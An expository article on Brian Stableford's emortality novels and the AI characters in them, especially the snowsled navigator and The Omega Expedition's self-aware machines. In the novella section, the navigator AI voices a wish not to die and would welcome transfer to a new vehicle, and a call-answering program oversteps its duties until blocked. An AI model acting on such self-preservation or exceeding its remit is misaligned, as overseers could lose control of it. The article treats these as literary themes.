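# Artificial intelligences in Brian Stableford's emortality novels and The Omega Expedition

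## What is the emortality sequence, and how was it written?

The emortality sequence is six linked science fiction novels by the British writer Brian Stableford, which the American publisher Tor released between 1998 and 2002. The books share an invented future history that runs from the middle of the twenty-first century to more than a thousand years later. Their main subject is what becomes of people and the Earth once people stop ageing. Artificial intelligence becomes central in the last novel, *The Omega Expedition*, where self-aware machines turn out to be a power in the solar system and have to come to terms with the long-lived descendants of humankind.

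Stableford (1948–2024) trained in biology and sociology, taught sociology at the University of Reading until 1988, and then wrote full time. He published about a hundred novels and more than a hundred volumes of translation, and he wrote widely on the history of science fiction.

### The word "emortality"

An emortal does not age or fall ill but can still die by accident, violence or choice. According to the Kirkus Reviews review of *The Fountains of Youth*, this is why the characters are not "immortal". In the novella *Mortimer Gray's History of Death*, which Stableford published in 1995 and later expanded into that novel, suicide is the most common cause of death among emortals and kills three times as many as accidents do.

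Emortality in this sense differs from a merely long life. Many characters in the sequence live well past a hundred because nanotechnology, machinery on the scale of molecules, repairs their bodies. The science fiction writer David Langford notes in his review of *Architects of Emortality*, on his site Ansible, that these treatments work only a few times before the brain wears out. True emortals are genetically engineered at the start of life. Ordinary adults therefore cannot become emortal, and an ageing generation has to leave the world to one that will not age.

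Stableford took the word "emortality" from the American biologist Alvin Silverstein, whose book *Conquest of Death* (1979) he credited in the acknowledgments to *Dark Ararat* (2002). Cheryl Morgan had said in a note to her 2001 interview with Stableford, for the online magazine *Strange Horizons*, that he coined "emortal". But the Kirkus review of *Conquest of Death*, published in 1979, quotes Silverstein's definition, "a condition in which 'natural death' is no longer inevitable", nearly two decades before the first of the novels. Silverstein thought emortality was imminent. The reviewer called the book irresponsible, pointing out that nobody yet understood ageing. Stableford's novels put the first generation of true emortals some five hundred years ahead.

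### *The Third Millennium* and its argument

The future history is more than a decade older than the novels. Stableford told Morgan that in 1983 several London book packagers (firms that sold publishers an idea for an illustrated book and then hired someone to write it) decided that 1984 would be a good year for books about the future. One of them, David Reynolds, wanted a history of the next hundred years, written from a future point of view. Stableford suggested covering a thousand. A prospective publisher complained that Stableford lacked the education to cover the physical sciences, so Langford joined the project. Their book, *The Third Millennium: A History of the World AD 2000–3000*, came out in 1985. According to Ansible's page on the book, it began as Stableford's work, with a biological and sociological emphasis, and Langford added speculative chapters on physics and technology.

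Neither man was happy with the finished book. Reynolds cut about 25,000 words from the typescript, and by Stableford's account the cuts removed everything that looked like an explanation. Reynolds then asked Langford for 23 extra jokes to fill the space. In Ansible's comic profile *Six and a Half Things You Didn't Know About Brian Stableford*, Langford portrays the pair begging radio interviewers to ignore the pictures and captions, which others had added, and to remember that the book was speculation, not prediction.

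The missing explanations made a case for optimism, which Stableford set out again for Morgan. He and Langford had agreed to be as hopeful as they could, but their future began with a near-term ecological catastrophe that they thought inevitable, and wars with atomic and biological weapons that they thought highly likely. Survivors of such a collapse might recognise that somebody has to manage the ecology of the whole planet. Genetic engineering would give them the means, by letting them redesign crops, organisms and eventually whole ecosystems. The same techniques would also lengthen human life enormously. People who expect to be alive in several hundred years will have to live with the results of present decisions, so long-term planning becomes, in Stableford's phrase, "an existential necessity". The shared work of managing the planet was to bring permanent peace.

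Morgan restated this as the claim that people will look after the Earth better once they live long enough to be harmed by their own mistakes. This captures the main idea, but Stableford's own wording was more guarded: he said only that one could imagine things going this way. In his scheme, long life comes too late to prevent the first catastrophe and is meant to make the recovery last. Stableford also had a practical reason for the optimism. In Langford's profile, he remarks that a writer who wants a thousand years of interesting history cannot start it with a world war.

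The novels keep this outline. Publishers Weekly's review of *Inherit the Earth* (1998) describes a humanity that has barely survived the Plague Wars of the twenty-first century and now lives 150 years or more on average. Its review of the next book, *Architects of Emortality* (1999), describes a background of biological warfare, a runaway greenhouse effect and the slow regrowth of lost forests.

The novels also complicate the argument. A long life gives each person a reason to want a well-managed planet, but it does not determine who should manage it or how to make everyone else cooperate. Stableford's answer in the fiction is ownership. The United Nations calls itself a world government, but real power rests with the MegaMall, a company formed through generations of mergers. Behind it lies a financial coup by Adam Zimmerman, "the Man Who Stole the World", which saved the Earth from environmental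 collapse, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Omega Expedition*. The coup happens in the twenty-first century, when nobody is emortal. In the novels, then, concentrated property achieves much of what the argument attributes to long life. Zimmerman's case still partly supports the argument, since he acts because he means to escape death himself.

Long life does not simply make people wise in these books. Stableford told Morgan that he expected good medical nanotechnology to make people reckless at first, with some addicted to extreme sports, and that most of those on Earth would later settle into sedentary, risk-free lives. Adventurous people would leave for the rest of the solar system, making those who stayed behind more set in their ways. Caution does not keep them safe, either. In the 1995 novella, the Earth's crust splits under the Coral Sea and 1.9 million people die, because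 everyone responsible for spotting threats to the planet has been watching for comets. Engineers then build defences against another such disaster, but Stableford says in the interview that these eventually fail.

### From unsold stories to six novels

Stableford had given up fiction in 1981 to concentrate on his academic career. He wrote three academic books, saw one of them published, and returned to writing stories. The first, in 1986, was "...And He Not Busy Being Born", a mock biography modelled on utopias in which a sleeper wakes in a better age, such as Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward 2000–1887*. Its middle section summarizes the history in *The Third Millennium*. A revised version of the story became the frame of *The Omega Expedition*, whose narrator also wakes after being frozen for centuries. This device is useful to an author with a lot to explain, because a newly woken man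 needs to be told about the world around him.

Other pieces followed quickly but did not sell. An early version of *Mortimer Gray's History of Death* combined a human history from the Stone Age to the year 3000 with the story of the centuries-long youth of the emortal writing it, but publishers found it too unconventional. Late in 1986 Stableford began *Les Fleurs du Mal*, a detective story in which the murder weapons are specially designed flowers. He offered it as an outline and sample in 1987, but nobody accepted it.

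Stableford chose a comic detective story because he distrusted thrillers for serious speculation. A thriller's ending is supposed to return the world to normal, which is a poor way to treat an invention that the author thinks might improve the world. He decided that he could borrow thriller plots only if he made them obvious caricatures.

Commercial success with a vampire novel, *The Empire of Fear*, and well-paid work for the games company Games Workshop let him leave his university post in 1988. In 1994 and 1995 he sold shortened versions of three pieces of the unsold material to American magazines: *Les Fleurs du Mal*, *Mortimer Gray's History of Death* and *Inherit the Earth*. The first was nominated for the Hugo and the second for the Nebula, science fiction's two best-known awards. This success led him to plan six novels. Three would expand the novellas, a fourth would develop a 1989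 story called "The Magic Bullet", a fifth would revive an abandoned novel, *Dark Ararat*, and the 1986 story would frame the whole series. Every British publisher of science fiction rejected the plan. David Hartwell, an editor at Tor, agreed to test the market with a single book.

Stableford described his career after *The Third Millennium*, with some self-mockery, as a quixotic attempt to get the deleted explanations on record. Reviewers did not always enjoy the result. Langford found that *Inherit the Earth* tended to alternate between kidnappings and lectures, and Kirkus Reviews complained that exposition slowed *The Omega Expedition* to a crawl. Stableford would hardly have disagreed, since he told Morgan that the thriller element in the last novel was "a hollow sham" and that the point was to compare the kinds of emortality on offer. The novels' conversations reveal more of his thinking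 about machines and other subjects than the chases do.

### The order of the novels

Hartwell chose to begin with *Inherit the Earth*, partly because it was close to a conventional thriller and partly because readers of the magazine *Analog* already knew the novella. He continued to commission one or two books at a time. Stableford made the safe choice of expanding the other two novellas next, before going back to the beginning of his chronology with *The Cassandra Complex*.

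Readers could easily mistake the order of the novels for a plan. Simon's Book Blog (2001) treated the first three as a finished trilogy. When the later ones appeared, its reviewer admired how a second trilogy seemed to go back and fill the gaps in the first, and he was disappointed to learn from the introduction to *The Omega Expedition* that the publisher's commissions had determined the order (Simon's Book Blog, 2003).

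The table follows the reading order that Stableford gave in that introduction. *Dark Ararat* fits that order awkwardly. Its starship leaves the solar system in the late twenty-first century, and the colonists wake after a voyage of more than seven hundred years, according to Simon's Book Blog (2003); news of them reaches Earth in the middle of the twenty-ninth century. By date, the story falls within the long life of Mortimer Gray, who was born in 2520, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Fountains of Youth* (2000). Stableford may have put it third because the sleeping colonists come from the world of the earliest books. *The Cassandra Complex* is set forty years after its publication, according to Kirkus Reviews.

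| Reading order | Novel | Published | Time of the action | Plot | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *The Cassandra Complex* | 2001 | About 2041 | A police scientist in England looks into the abduction of a geneticist who has hidden a discovery about longevity. | Kirkus Reviews |
| 2 | *Inherit the Earth* | 1998 | Late 22nd century | Terrorists accuse a revered dead scientist of having caused the plagues he ended, and draw in his son. | Publishers Weekly |
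| 3 | *Dark Ararat* | 2002 | Between about 2780 and 2850 | A newly thawed policeman investigates a murder among colonists on a planet whose life does not depend on DNA. | Simon's Book Blog |
| 4 | *Architects of Emortality* | 1999 | End of the 25th century | Two detectives and a flower designer named Oscar Wilde follow a trail of murders by engineered plants. | Ansible |
| 5 | *The Fountains of Youth* | 2000 | 2520 to after 3020 | Mortimer Gray, one of the first true emortals, recounts his life and the writing of his history of death. | Publishers Weekly |
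| 6 | *The Omega Expedition* | 2002 | 33rd or 35th century | A man frozen in the 22nd century wakes as war threatens the posthumans (humanity's altered descendants) and the self-aware machines. | Kirkus Reviews |

The date in the last row is uncertain because published descriptions disagree. Kirkus Reviews puts the awakening in the thirty-third century, while Publishers Weekly and Tor Publishing Group's page for *The Omega Expedition* put it in the thirty-fifth. The earlier date fits better with a sleeper from the late twenty-second century who has been frozen for roughly a thousand years.

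Dates and details also differ between the novellas and the novels based on them. In the novella, Mortimer Gray is born in the twenty-ninth century, six men and six women raise him, and his ship sinks in September 2901. In the novel, he is born in 2520, more than three hundred years earlier, and eight adults raise him in the Himalayas. His fellow survivor Emily Marchant is eight years old in both versions. The novella dates the last children born without the engineering for emortality to the twenty-eighth century, whereas in the novel Gray belongs to the first emortal generation. Dates in the novella therefore cannot be used to establish the chronology of the novels, even for scenes that appear in both.

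The plan for the final book may have changed too. When Stableford outlined *The Omega Expedition* for Morgan in 2001, before it came out, he mentioned the revived sleepers, a kidnapping by apparent space pirates and a choice among several kinds of emortality, but he didn't mention machines. He may have been protecting a surprise, or the machines may have become more important as he wrote.

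## What part do intelligent machines play before the last novel?

Machines that talk and solve problems are common in Stableford's future, but before *The Omega Expedition* they mostly stay in the background, answering calls and steering vehicles. The main exception is a conversation near the end of the 1995 novella *Mortimer Gray's History of Death*, between a historian and the AI that navigates his vehicle. They are under the Arctic ice, and both expect to die. The AI tells him that it would rather not die, and Stableford gives reasons both to believe and to doubt this claim.

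### Servants and stand-ins

The novella's narrator, Mortimer Gray, becomes famous after 2977, when the fourth volume of his history of death comes out amid widespread fascination with the Thanatics, a small number of young emortals who kill themselves in front of crowds. His comments about them in broadcast interviews make him a hero to the Thanatics, who invite him to attend their suicides. To escape the attention, he moves to northern Canada in 2989 and hands all his calls to a "Personal Simulation" program, which answers using his face. With practice, the program becomes so clever and ambitious that it starts giving live television interviews. It talks at great length in them without saying anything of substance, but Gray eventually installs a block to stop it. He tells this as a joke and doesn't wonder what the program thought of the block.

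Emily Marchant, who as a child saved Gray from a shipwreck, has a simulacrum of her own by the time he calls her two centuries later. Gray also mentions mechanical "human analogues", which are commonplace by then. He says their development has so far moved away from that of human beings.

### The accident under the ice

Gray publishes the last volume of his history in 3088 and then cannot find anything else worth doing, so he travels. In Severnaya Zemlya, an archipelago north of Siberia, his one-man snowsled falls through a cleft in the ice and sinks to the bottom of the ocean. The sled's navigator apologises at once and tells him that such an accident should have been impossible. Gray, who was aboard a supposedly unsinkable ship when it went down in his youth, remarks that this time they are at least the right way up.

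The navigator thinks it can keep the air breathable for 48 hours if Gray moves as little as possible. It is confident of only about 30 hours of warmth, and it can't promise that the hull will withstand the pressure even for that long. When Gray asks for the odds of a rescue, it objects that there are too many unknowns. He suggests fifty-fifty, which it says would be optimistic, and then one in a thousand, which it says would "thankfully" be pessimistic. It settles on roughly one in ten. Its distress call is probably going out, but the pressure has damaged its receiver, so they won't know that help is coming until it arrives. Gray concludes that they are probably as good as dead. The navigator agrees, then adds that the true odds might be nearer one in three.

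After a silence, Gray asks whether it is afraid of dying. It says without qualification that it would "rather not" die. It is more careful about fear, and says it would call itself terrified if not for the unsettled question of whether machines can be truly self-conscious. The distinction is sensible because being terrified requires feeling something, whereas a machine can prefer one outcome to another, at least in the sense of working to bring it about, without being conscious.

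Gray is not afraid, and he isn't sure whether to be proud of that. Perhaps his studies have prepared him, or perhaps he has lived so long that nothing moves him. He admits that he hasn't done much with himself lately. The navigator suggests, in what he takes for sarcasm, that he try steering a snowsled for a while, where he would find his options "uncomfortably cramped". Gray says that if somebody scrapped the sled and moved the AI into a starship, it would no longer be itself. It replies that right now it would happily take the risk, and asks whether he wouldn't. Instead of answering, Gray talks about a feverish Thanatic who once broke into his home, told him that death was a kind of transcendence and tried to infect him with the disease that killed her.

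The navigator offers to put Gray to sleep. When he refuses, it is glad, because it doesn't want to be alone, "even if I am only an AI". It wonders whether it has gone insane. Gray assures it that they are both sane and that the wait would be much harder if they weren't together. He says that at least he finished his book. The navigator asks whether he is certain the book is complete. Gray answers that in one sense no history can be complete, because the world goes on, but his own reached a conclusion that was true and satisfied him. The navigator tells him that this makes very good sense.

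Rescue comes sooner than either expected because the navigator's information was out of date. An automated submarine reaches them within three hours and saves, in Gray's words, "myself and my AI friend". A second submarine, with a captain aboard, then picks Gray up.

### Scripted comfort or a companion?

Gray's own explanation, given in the middle of the scene, is that the sled's emergency subroutines had taken over and that its talk of fear was "just some psycho-programmer's idea of what I needed to hear".

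Much of the dialogue fits this reading. The navigator borrows one of Gray's phrases, which he takes as an attempt to create a feeling of kinship. It compliments him on his expertise, and when he states the odds at their bleakest, it immediately offers better ones. Even the navigator's fear would have a use, since a designer who wanted to steady Gray would have good reason to give him a frightened companion. In the shipwreck he drew his courage from a frightened eight-year-old who expected him to act, and under the ice he thinks of her almost at once.

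Other details fit Gray's theory less well. He says the navigator would tell him whatever he seemed to want to hear, but it began by offering him one chance in ten, when his real prospects were much better. It also teased him about his idleness and expressed doubts about his life's work, which is not obviously soothing. A defender of the theory could say that a good designer would include some unwelcome remarks, since nobody takes comfort from an obvious flatterer. That may be right, but it makes the theory very hard to test, because welcome and unwelcome remarks would both count as signs of a script.

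Gray says that he "knew" the conversation was fake, but he hasn't examined the machine. His own experience should have made him more cautious, because his answering program outgrew its duties with practice and went beyond what he wanted from it. Even if the whole conversation was scripted, that would not prove that the navigator felt nothing. Gray says his own self-control comes partly from biofeedback training and the technology inside his body, and nobody concludes from this that he has no feelings.

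Gray's conduct doesn't settle the matter either. He resolves to treat every question as part of a real conversation, but he might do this only to comfort himself, since the pretence works only while he keeps it up. He also tries to hide from the navigator that he has seen through it, and privately he calls it a liar and a hypocrite. Strictly, only something with beliefs of its own can be a hypocrite. Gray may just be swearing at it, as people swear at machines, and "my AI friend" may be a joke. Still, he uses that phrase when describing the time after the rescue, when he no longer needs cheering up.

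Later events support the navigator on one point. The submarine's captain brings news of distant organisms that consume all other life, and Gray realises that, although his book is finished, he will one day have to write the history of another war with death. The navigator's question was therefore better than he had thought, although a program designed to keep a conversation going could have asked it by luck. The navigator does not reappear in the novella, and Gray does not return to the question of what it felt.

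### Copied minds and the move to a starship

Gray's remark about the starship touches on his decades-long public argument with the Cyborganizers, a movement that wants to join living bodies to machines and eventually to copy minds into inorganic matter.

The Cyborganizers argue that genetic engineers have won one battle against death, but nobody has shown that emortality treatment will keep people alive for more than a few centuries. Cells still make errors when they copy their DNA, and hundreds or even thousands of people a year die of causes related to age. Silicon lasts longer than flesh, and only machine-makers can build bodies that will work in truly extreme environments. The Cyborganizers conclude that people need "not just life but afterlife" and should transcribe their personalities into a more durable material.

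Gray concedes that the Cyborganizers have a point about the limits of the treatment. Their quarrel with him is partly about his work as a historian. The eighth volume of his history treats experiments in joining people to machines as marginal and a symptom of the worry that a very long life would be dull. His critics find this hypocritical in a man who condemned an earlier generation for closing their minds to Ali Zaman, the inventor of true emortality. The quarrel is also about publicity, since Gray is a minor celebrity and the movement wants attention and sponsors. In a broadcast debate, one of the younger Cyborganizers, Lok Cho Kam, accuses him of producing a pornography of death, whose silent text and still pictures serve to excite the reader. Gray partly agrees, saying that he wants to heighten the response because people who no longer fear death cannot otherwise grasp what it meant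 to their ancestors.

By the tenth volume the Cyborganizers had a more ambitious idea, which they called "multiple life". Copies of one mind would live in several bodies, and some would long outlast the original. They hoped Gray would recognise this as the final victory over death, but he refused. Stableford only briefly summarises Gray's reply that each copy is a separate individual and must face the world alone. In the same volume Gray maintains that no technology can ever make an individual mind indestructible.

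Together, these claims imply that copying a person increases the number of people who can die without making any of them safe. If a woman has two copies made of herself and then drowns, she is still dead. The copies have her memories, but each has lived its own life since the copying, and each may die in time too.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks copying abolishes death, but it is less effective against the more modest view that a copy preserves much of what people care about. A dying person may want somebody to finish her work and look after her friends, and a copy could do both even if it were someone else. The summary of the tenth volume doesn't discuss this possibility, or the case of a mind that moves only once and leaves no duplicate.

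Moving the navigator to a starship would be a transfer of that kind. Gray imagines the sled scrapped, which would leave only one navigator, but he still thinks the result would be "something else", so his reason must be something other than duplication. He seems to believe that a mind belongs to the body and the work it has, which would fit the way he has lived. Years earlier, on the Moon, he had argued with Khan Mirafzal, one of the four-armed people engineered for life without gravity. Mirafzal told him that someone with unlimited time could become whatever he wanted, and that joining people to machines would open up "a whole new dimension of freedom". Gray answered that it was important to have somewhere to belong. Not long before the accident he again thought of leaving Earth, and again decided that he didn't want the bodily changes this would require. The navigator, which is tired of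 its sled, seems closer to Mirafzal's view than to Gray's.

The navigator could reasonably answer Gray with an example from Gray's own life. Looking back on his second marriage, Gray says that he "was a different person then" and has entirely lost touch with that person, yet he still counts those years as part of his life. If a man can forget so much and still count as having survived, it isn't clear why the navigator couldn't survive a change of vehicle.

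Gray wants to know whether copying or transfer would defeat death, and he thinks it would not. But the navigator, sitting on the sea bed with perhaps one chance in ten, needs only to believe that a doubtful kind of survival is better than none.

### The novel-length version

*The Fountains of Youth* (2000) takes its title from the eighth volume of Gray's history, the one that annoyed the Cyborganizers. In the novella, Gray's memories alternate with impersonal accounts of each volume and its critics. The novel is his autobiography, and death is closer to him from the beginning. In the opening chapter, which Macmillan published online, he explains that all eight of his foster parents are mortal. The treatments that prolong their lives are dangerous and can erase a patient's mind while the body survives.

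The chapter also introduces a hope that depends on machines but doesn't require copying minds into them. One of Gray's parents, Papa Domenico, is devoted to a "Universe Without Limits", evidently a virtual one, which he thinks people can enter from anywhere on Earth. Another, Mama Siorane, wants the young Gray to know "brute reality" instead. Gray says that both were right in their ways, but warns that he will write little about virtual utopias in his autobiography.

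The new political material concerns people. According to Kirkus Reviews, the young Gray meets Julius Ngomi, one of the Earth's true rulers, and Emily Marchant grows up to be a rich sculptor and builder in ice who moves to the outer solar system. Both later take part in a dispute over the future of humankind. In the novella, Gray sees Emily only once after their rescue, during a short visit in Australia.

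The Publishers Weekly review does mention experiments that turn people into cyborgs, as one of several changes going on around Gray. Simon's Book Blog describes him as a near-hermit with no interest in technology, and finds his long run of narrow escapes hard to believe. None of these three reviews mentions the navigator or any other thinking machine, and neither does Stableford's interview with Morgan. Reviews and interviews leave out a great deal, so this is weak evidence about the books, but it suggests that readers had little to prepare them for *The Omega Expedition*, in which Gray returns and self-aware machines take an interest in him.

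## What do the self-aware machines want in The Omega Expedition, and how do they bargain with people?

By the time of *The Omega Expedition*, machines are no longer just servants and may go to war. According to Kirkus Reviews, the conflict that threatens the solar system involves self-aware, "ultrasmart" machines as well as many kinds of posthuman. The review raises the questions of why machines would fight and what they want with two men, Adam Zimmerman and Mortimer Gray, but it does not reveal the answers or any terms the two sides reach. The plot and the earlier stories suggest why these men might matter to the machines and why both sides would have reason to make peace, though this is inference.

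### The sleepers and their hosts

Zimmerman used the profits of his twenty-first-century financial coup to set up a foundation for emortality research, then had himself frozen before he could die. *The Omega Expedition by Brian Stableford* (2008), a blog review of the novel, identifies the foundation as the Ahasuerus Foundation, which eventually developed true emortality. The name is ominous, because Ahasuerus is a traditional name for the Wandering Jew, whose long life is a punishment in Christian legend: he must walk the Earth until the Second Coming. Stableford knew the legend well, having edited the anthology *Tales of the Wandering Jew* in 1991.

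The novel opens with Gray's biography of Zimmerman. It draws on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, for whom facing one's own death was central to human existence. Most of the rest is about Madoc Tamlin, a fixer from the twenty-second century who first appeared in *Inherit the Earth*. After about a thousand years, he wakes in a space habitat whose people are sexless. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Stableford, Brian 1948–* places the habitat on the far side of the sun, but Tor Publishing Group places it in the outer solar system.

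Davida Berenike Columella, the posthuman who wakes Tamlin, looks like a young girl. She has also revived Christine Caine, a mass murderer from his era who was sentenced to be frozen. Davida tells Tamlin that her people are testing the procedure on him and Caine before they try it on Zimmerman. Tamlin does not accept this explanation, although Publishers Weekly does.

Davida's story is partly reasonable, since Tamlin has been frozen for nearly as long as Zimmerman and reviving him would be a useful rehearsal. But thousands of other people are still frozen, and hardly anyone has shown interest in waking them. The need for an old body does not explain why Davida's people would choose a notorious killer. Tamlin also has his own reason to be suspicious, because he cannot remember when or why he was frozen, and in his day freezing was done to hardened criminals.

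He is also never certain that what he sees is real and not a sophisticated virtual reality. This puts him in a poor position to bargain, because his hosts may have faked the evidence he would use to check their story. Under the Arctic ice, Gray doubted only the navigator's sincerity, but a person negotiating with a very capable machine might have to doubt his surroundings as well.

### Why Zimmerman's choice might matter

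Each of the rival posthuman factions favours its own kind of emortality, according to Publishers Weekly. In the outline that Stableford gave Morgan in 2001, a small group of mortals must decide which kind would suit them best. One option would come from the strange biology of the planet in *Dark Ararat*. The book would also develop the flawed emortality that Morgan Miller discovers in *The Cassandra Complex*.

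Zimmerman's medical decision matters to the factions because he is the near-mythic founder of the movement that produced the emortals, and whichever faction won him over could claim his blessing. He is also unusually impartial because he has never belonged to any of them, though he knows almost nothing about the world in which he would have to live with the result.

The machines would have a similar interest in Zimmerman if they had their own kind of survival to offer. The obvious candidate is copying a mind into inorganic matter, which the Cyborganizers wanted. But Stableford did not mention this to Morgan, and Publishers Weekly does not list the kinds of survival on offer. The machines may just as well want Zimmerman for something other than his endorsement.

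### Why Gray might matter

According to Tor's synopsis, Gray comes to the revival because he is anxious to learn how a mortal mind works. He has written about death for centuries but never expected to die of old age, whereas Zimmerman arranged his whole life around that expectation. This doesn't explain why the machines are interested in Gray.

Readers of the 1995 novella would probably think first of the navigator, the one machine known to have talked with Gray about dying, though Kirkus does not mention it. But Gray's writings could also interest a self-aware machine that had never heard of that conversation.

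In the first volume of his history, which Stableford summarises in the novella, Gray argues that people became human through a shared war against death. Human babies are born at a much earlier stage of development than the young of other species, so they need more protection, but they can also learn more from those who raise them. Families worked together to keep children alive. Because helping others brought help in return, this cooperation spread to tribes and eventually to nations. Consciousness and culture developed alongside a keen awareness of death, which people expressed by burying and mourning their dead.

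Gray therefore objects to histories that measure human progress by tools, from the Stone Age to the Iron Age. Tools survived for archaeologists to find, but he thinks people invented things in the first place because they were fighting death. He cites early palaeontologists who found a Neanderthal in what looked like a grave, with the remains of a garland of flowers. He thinks it was natural that they felt an immediate kinship with the Neanderthal.

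In his book, Gray argues that awareness of death made people human. If so, a machine that knows it can be destroyed, and cares, has something important in common with people. That is awkward for anyone who regards intelligent machines as mere tools, and such a machine could use the book to make a good case for being treated as kin.

One weakness of the argument is that Gray cares about more than the wish to survive. He thinks funerals and mourning gave human life its meaning by imposing a moral order on the fact of death. The navigator would rather not have died, but that alone would not meet Gray's standard. A machine that mourned another machine would come much closer. Gray himself does not extend the theory to the navigator.

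### The Afterlife

The threat that the novel calls the Afterlife comes from the novella, in which Gray hears about all-consuming organisms after his rescue. Kirkus describes the novel's Afterlife as voracious, virus-like entities that endanger both machines and posthumans.

The Afterlife's name recalls the Cyborganizers' slogan about "afterlife". If the Afterlife endangers machines too, people can't escape it by moving into one, which supports Gray's side of his quarrel with the Cyborganizers.

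A common enemy gives machines and posthumans a strong reason not to fight each other. War would use up resources both may need later, and might destroy the only allies either could find. They can at least try to negotiate, whereas nobody can bargain with something like a virus. In Gray's terms, the cooperation that once spread from families to nations would now have to include machines.

Stableford also uses the danger to apply his old argument about long life and planning to the machines. If they expect to last as long as emortals, they too may still be around when a distant threat arrives.

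A shared danger does not guarantee cooperation. Each side might hope that the other would do most of the fighting, and they would still have to agree on who commands the defences and who pays for them. If the Afterlife is still far away, a hostile neighbour may seem the more urgent threat, and a side that fears an attack may strike first. The posthumans are also divided, so a promise from one faction might not bind the others.

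The ending seems hopeful but leaves some things unresolved. The blogger who reviewed the book in 2008 thought Stableford's world was too complicated for its future to look entirely simple and happy, but found "at least hope". The blogger also wrote that things do not go to plan for the foundation, and that how Zimmerman deals with his resurrection makes a good epilogue.

### The missing machines and the novel's reception

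Stableford did not mention the machines in 2001, but this is weak evidence that he added them late, because Publishers Weekly and Tor also left them out when describing the finished book. He also described the kidnappers as "apparently" space pirates, which suggests that he was holding back part of the plot.

Critics mostly admired the ideas more than the storytelling. Kirkus found the ideas fascinating and the book a worthwhile end to the series, despite its heavy exposition. It preferred *Dark Ararat*, however. Publishers Weekly thought some of the characters flat but praised the treatment of posthuman life and said persistent readers would be well rewarded. Roland Green, in *Booklist*, called the novel "a satisfying conclusion". *Locus* magazine included it in its recommended reading.

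These judgements are compatible, since a book can be slow and still have a lot to offer. Some of the talk is hard to avoid because the characters are choosing among unfamiliar ways to live and need to understand the choices. But the subject doesn't account for all of it. The critic John Clute also described the substance of *Streaking*, Stableford's 2005 novel about an English earl and his family's luck, as a long series of discussions, and he thought the talk brilliant at points and "never dumb".

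## How does the fiction compare with Stableford's nonfiction on people and machines?

In a long 1999 essay, and in interviews before and after it, Stableford argued about the future mainly in terms of biotechnology. He mentioned intelligent machines, if at all, as something other writers had made attractive. He went much further into the subject in *The Omega Expedition*.

### The case for biotechnology

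In 1991 Stableford was guest of honour at a science fiction convention in Linköping, Sweden. In *Interview with Brian Stableford*, he told Andreas Björklind that he was "somewhat of a propagandist for bio-technology". He thought many people had false ideas about genetic engineering, and he wanted to correct them.

Stableford set out his reasons in his 1999 essay *Biotechnology and Speculative Fiction*. It starts with the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's argument in *Daedalus* (1923) that people see a new physical or chemical invention as an insult to some god, but a new biological one as a perversion. Haldane added that the perversion in time becomes a custom nobody questions. Stableford thought later fiction had proved Haldane right. When the writer James Blish surveyed biological science fiction in 1951, he found only one story that showed a sensible use of biotechnology, and most of the others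 were about making monsters.

Stableford had met the same reaction. An illustrator dropped out of his book *Future Man* (1984) over conscientious objections to anything that might favour genetic engineering. On the publicity tour for *The Third Millennium*, no interviewer seemed able to understand that he and Langford meant the society at the end of the book to be a good one.

The philosopher C. E. M. Joad claimed in 1930 that anyone writing about the future has a duty to be gloomy, because irritated readers might set out to prove the prediction false. Stableford allowed that this may have worked for stories about nuclear war, but he thought it had failed badly with biotechnology, where decades of frightening stories had helped make the public hostile to even the most harmless inventions. He concluded that at least some writers now had a duty to be optimistic about biotechnology and to imagine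 societies that used it boldly and well. His evidence for blaming the stories is thin. Haldane predicted the hostility before most of the stories were written, so they may only have reflected a fear that people already had.

Stableford treated machines as biotechnology's competition in this argument. He complained that fans of cyberpunk, the computer-minded science fiction of the 1980s, found cyborgs (part human, part machine) and copied minds "far more glamorous and comforting" than people altered by biology. Cyborgs had always had defenders in fiction, but he could find no such balance for biotechnology before 1980, and little afterwards. He made fun of some of the enthusiasts as men who might enjoy being wired to their cars and guns, but he didn't argue that they were wrong about what machines could do.

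This helps to explain why machines play only a minor part in the sequence for so long. Stableford was defending a technology that had little support in fiction, whereas machines already had plenty. He named *Inherit the Earth* and *Architects of Emortality* among the books he had written to do his duty as an optimist.

The explanation is incomplete, though. Stableford did not give it in either interview, and he was still defending biotechnology when he talked to Morgan in 2001, a year before machines became central to the last novel. That novel's design may account for the change. It compares different kinds of emortality, so if one kind involved machines, the book could hardly ignore them, and an advocate of the biological kind would have good reason to test it against its most glamorous rival. But this is a guess, since Stableford did not mention a mechanical option when he outlined the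 book.

### A suicidal robot

*The Third Millennium* contains at least one intelligent machine, a depressed humanoid robot that reads a lot of Dostoevsky and becomes suicidal. Langford mentioned it in *A Load of Crystal Balls*, a talk he gave at the British convention Novacon in 1985. He introduced the robot with a theory he credited to the novelist John Sladek, that science fiction is full of human-shaped robots because its fans secretly want to create artificial people. Under this theory, engineers will build humanoid robots as soon as they can because the idea is fun, even though the human shape is inefficient.

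Ten years after the book came out, Stableford published the novella in which the navigator tells Gray that it would rather not die. Although the robot wants to die and the navigator wants to live, both seem to care about their own existence, as an ordinary tool does not. But the robot is poor evidence of what Stableford believed, because it is a joke in a book that he and Langford both insisted was speculation, and Langford, who had to supply the extra jokes, may have written it. Langford said that Stableford covered the sociology, biology, politics, economics and philosophy while he himself covered subjects such as physics, but he did not say which of them wrote about robots.

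Langford also wrote a parody of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which he couldn't fit into the book. In his version a robot guards its own existence with lethal weapons "because a robot is bloody expensive". This robot would protect itself only for its owner's sake. The navigator's self-protection may also serve only other people's interests, because a company that makes snowsleds would want its machines to avoid being destroyed.

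Biology seems to have mattered much more than robots in *The Third Millennium*. The *Los Angeles Times* review called bioengineering the authors' "new panacea" and described the new peoples of the later centuries, including "merpeople" and "starpeople", as genetically engineered. It mentioned no intelligent machines, although the reviewer found the book very tedious and may have passed over them. Langford's talk includes one hint of a closer connection between minds and technology. In the book's twenty-eighth century, people can acquire information by direct transfer to the brain, although they still read.

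### The essay and the encyclopedias

Stableford told Björklind about a long essay in his story collection *Sexual Chemistry* that began as a lecture to young scientists and engineers in Tokyo. This was probably "Mankind in the Third Millennium". The bibliographic site Author Wars lists that essay in the collection and dates it to 1988, and Ansible's profile says Stableford left for a futurology conference in Tokyo in 1987. A library record lists the essay in the journal *Social Biology and Human Affairs* in 1989. Stableford described it as an essay about the sociology of technology and the potential of biotechnology to remould society. His description places it with his advocacy and doesn't mention machine minds.

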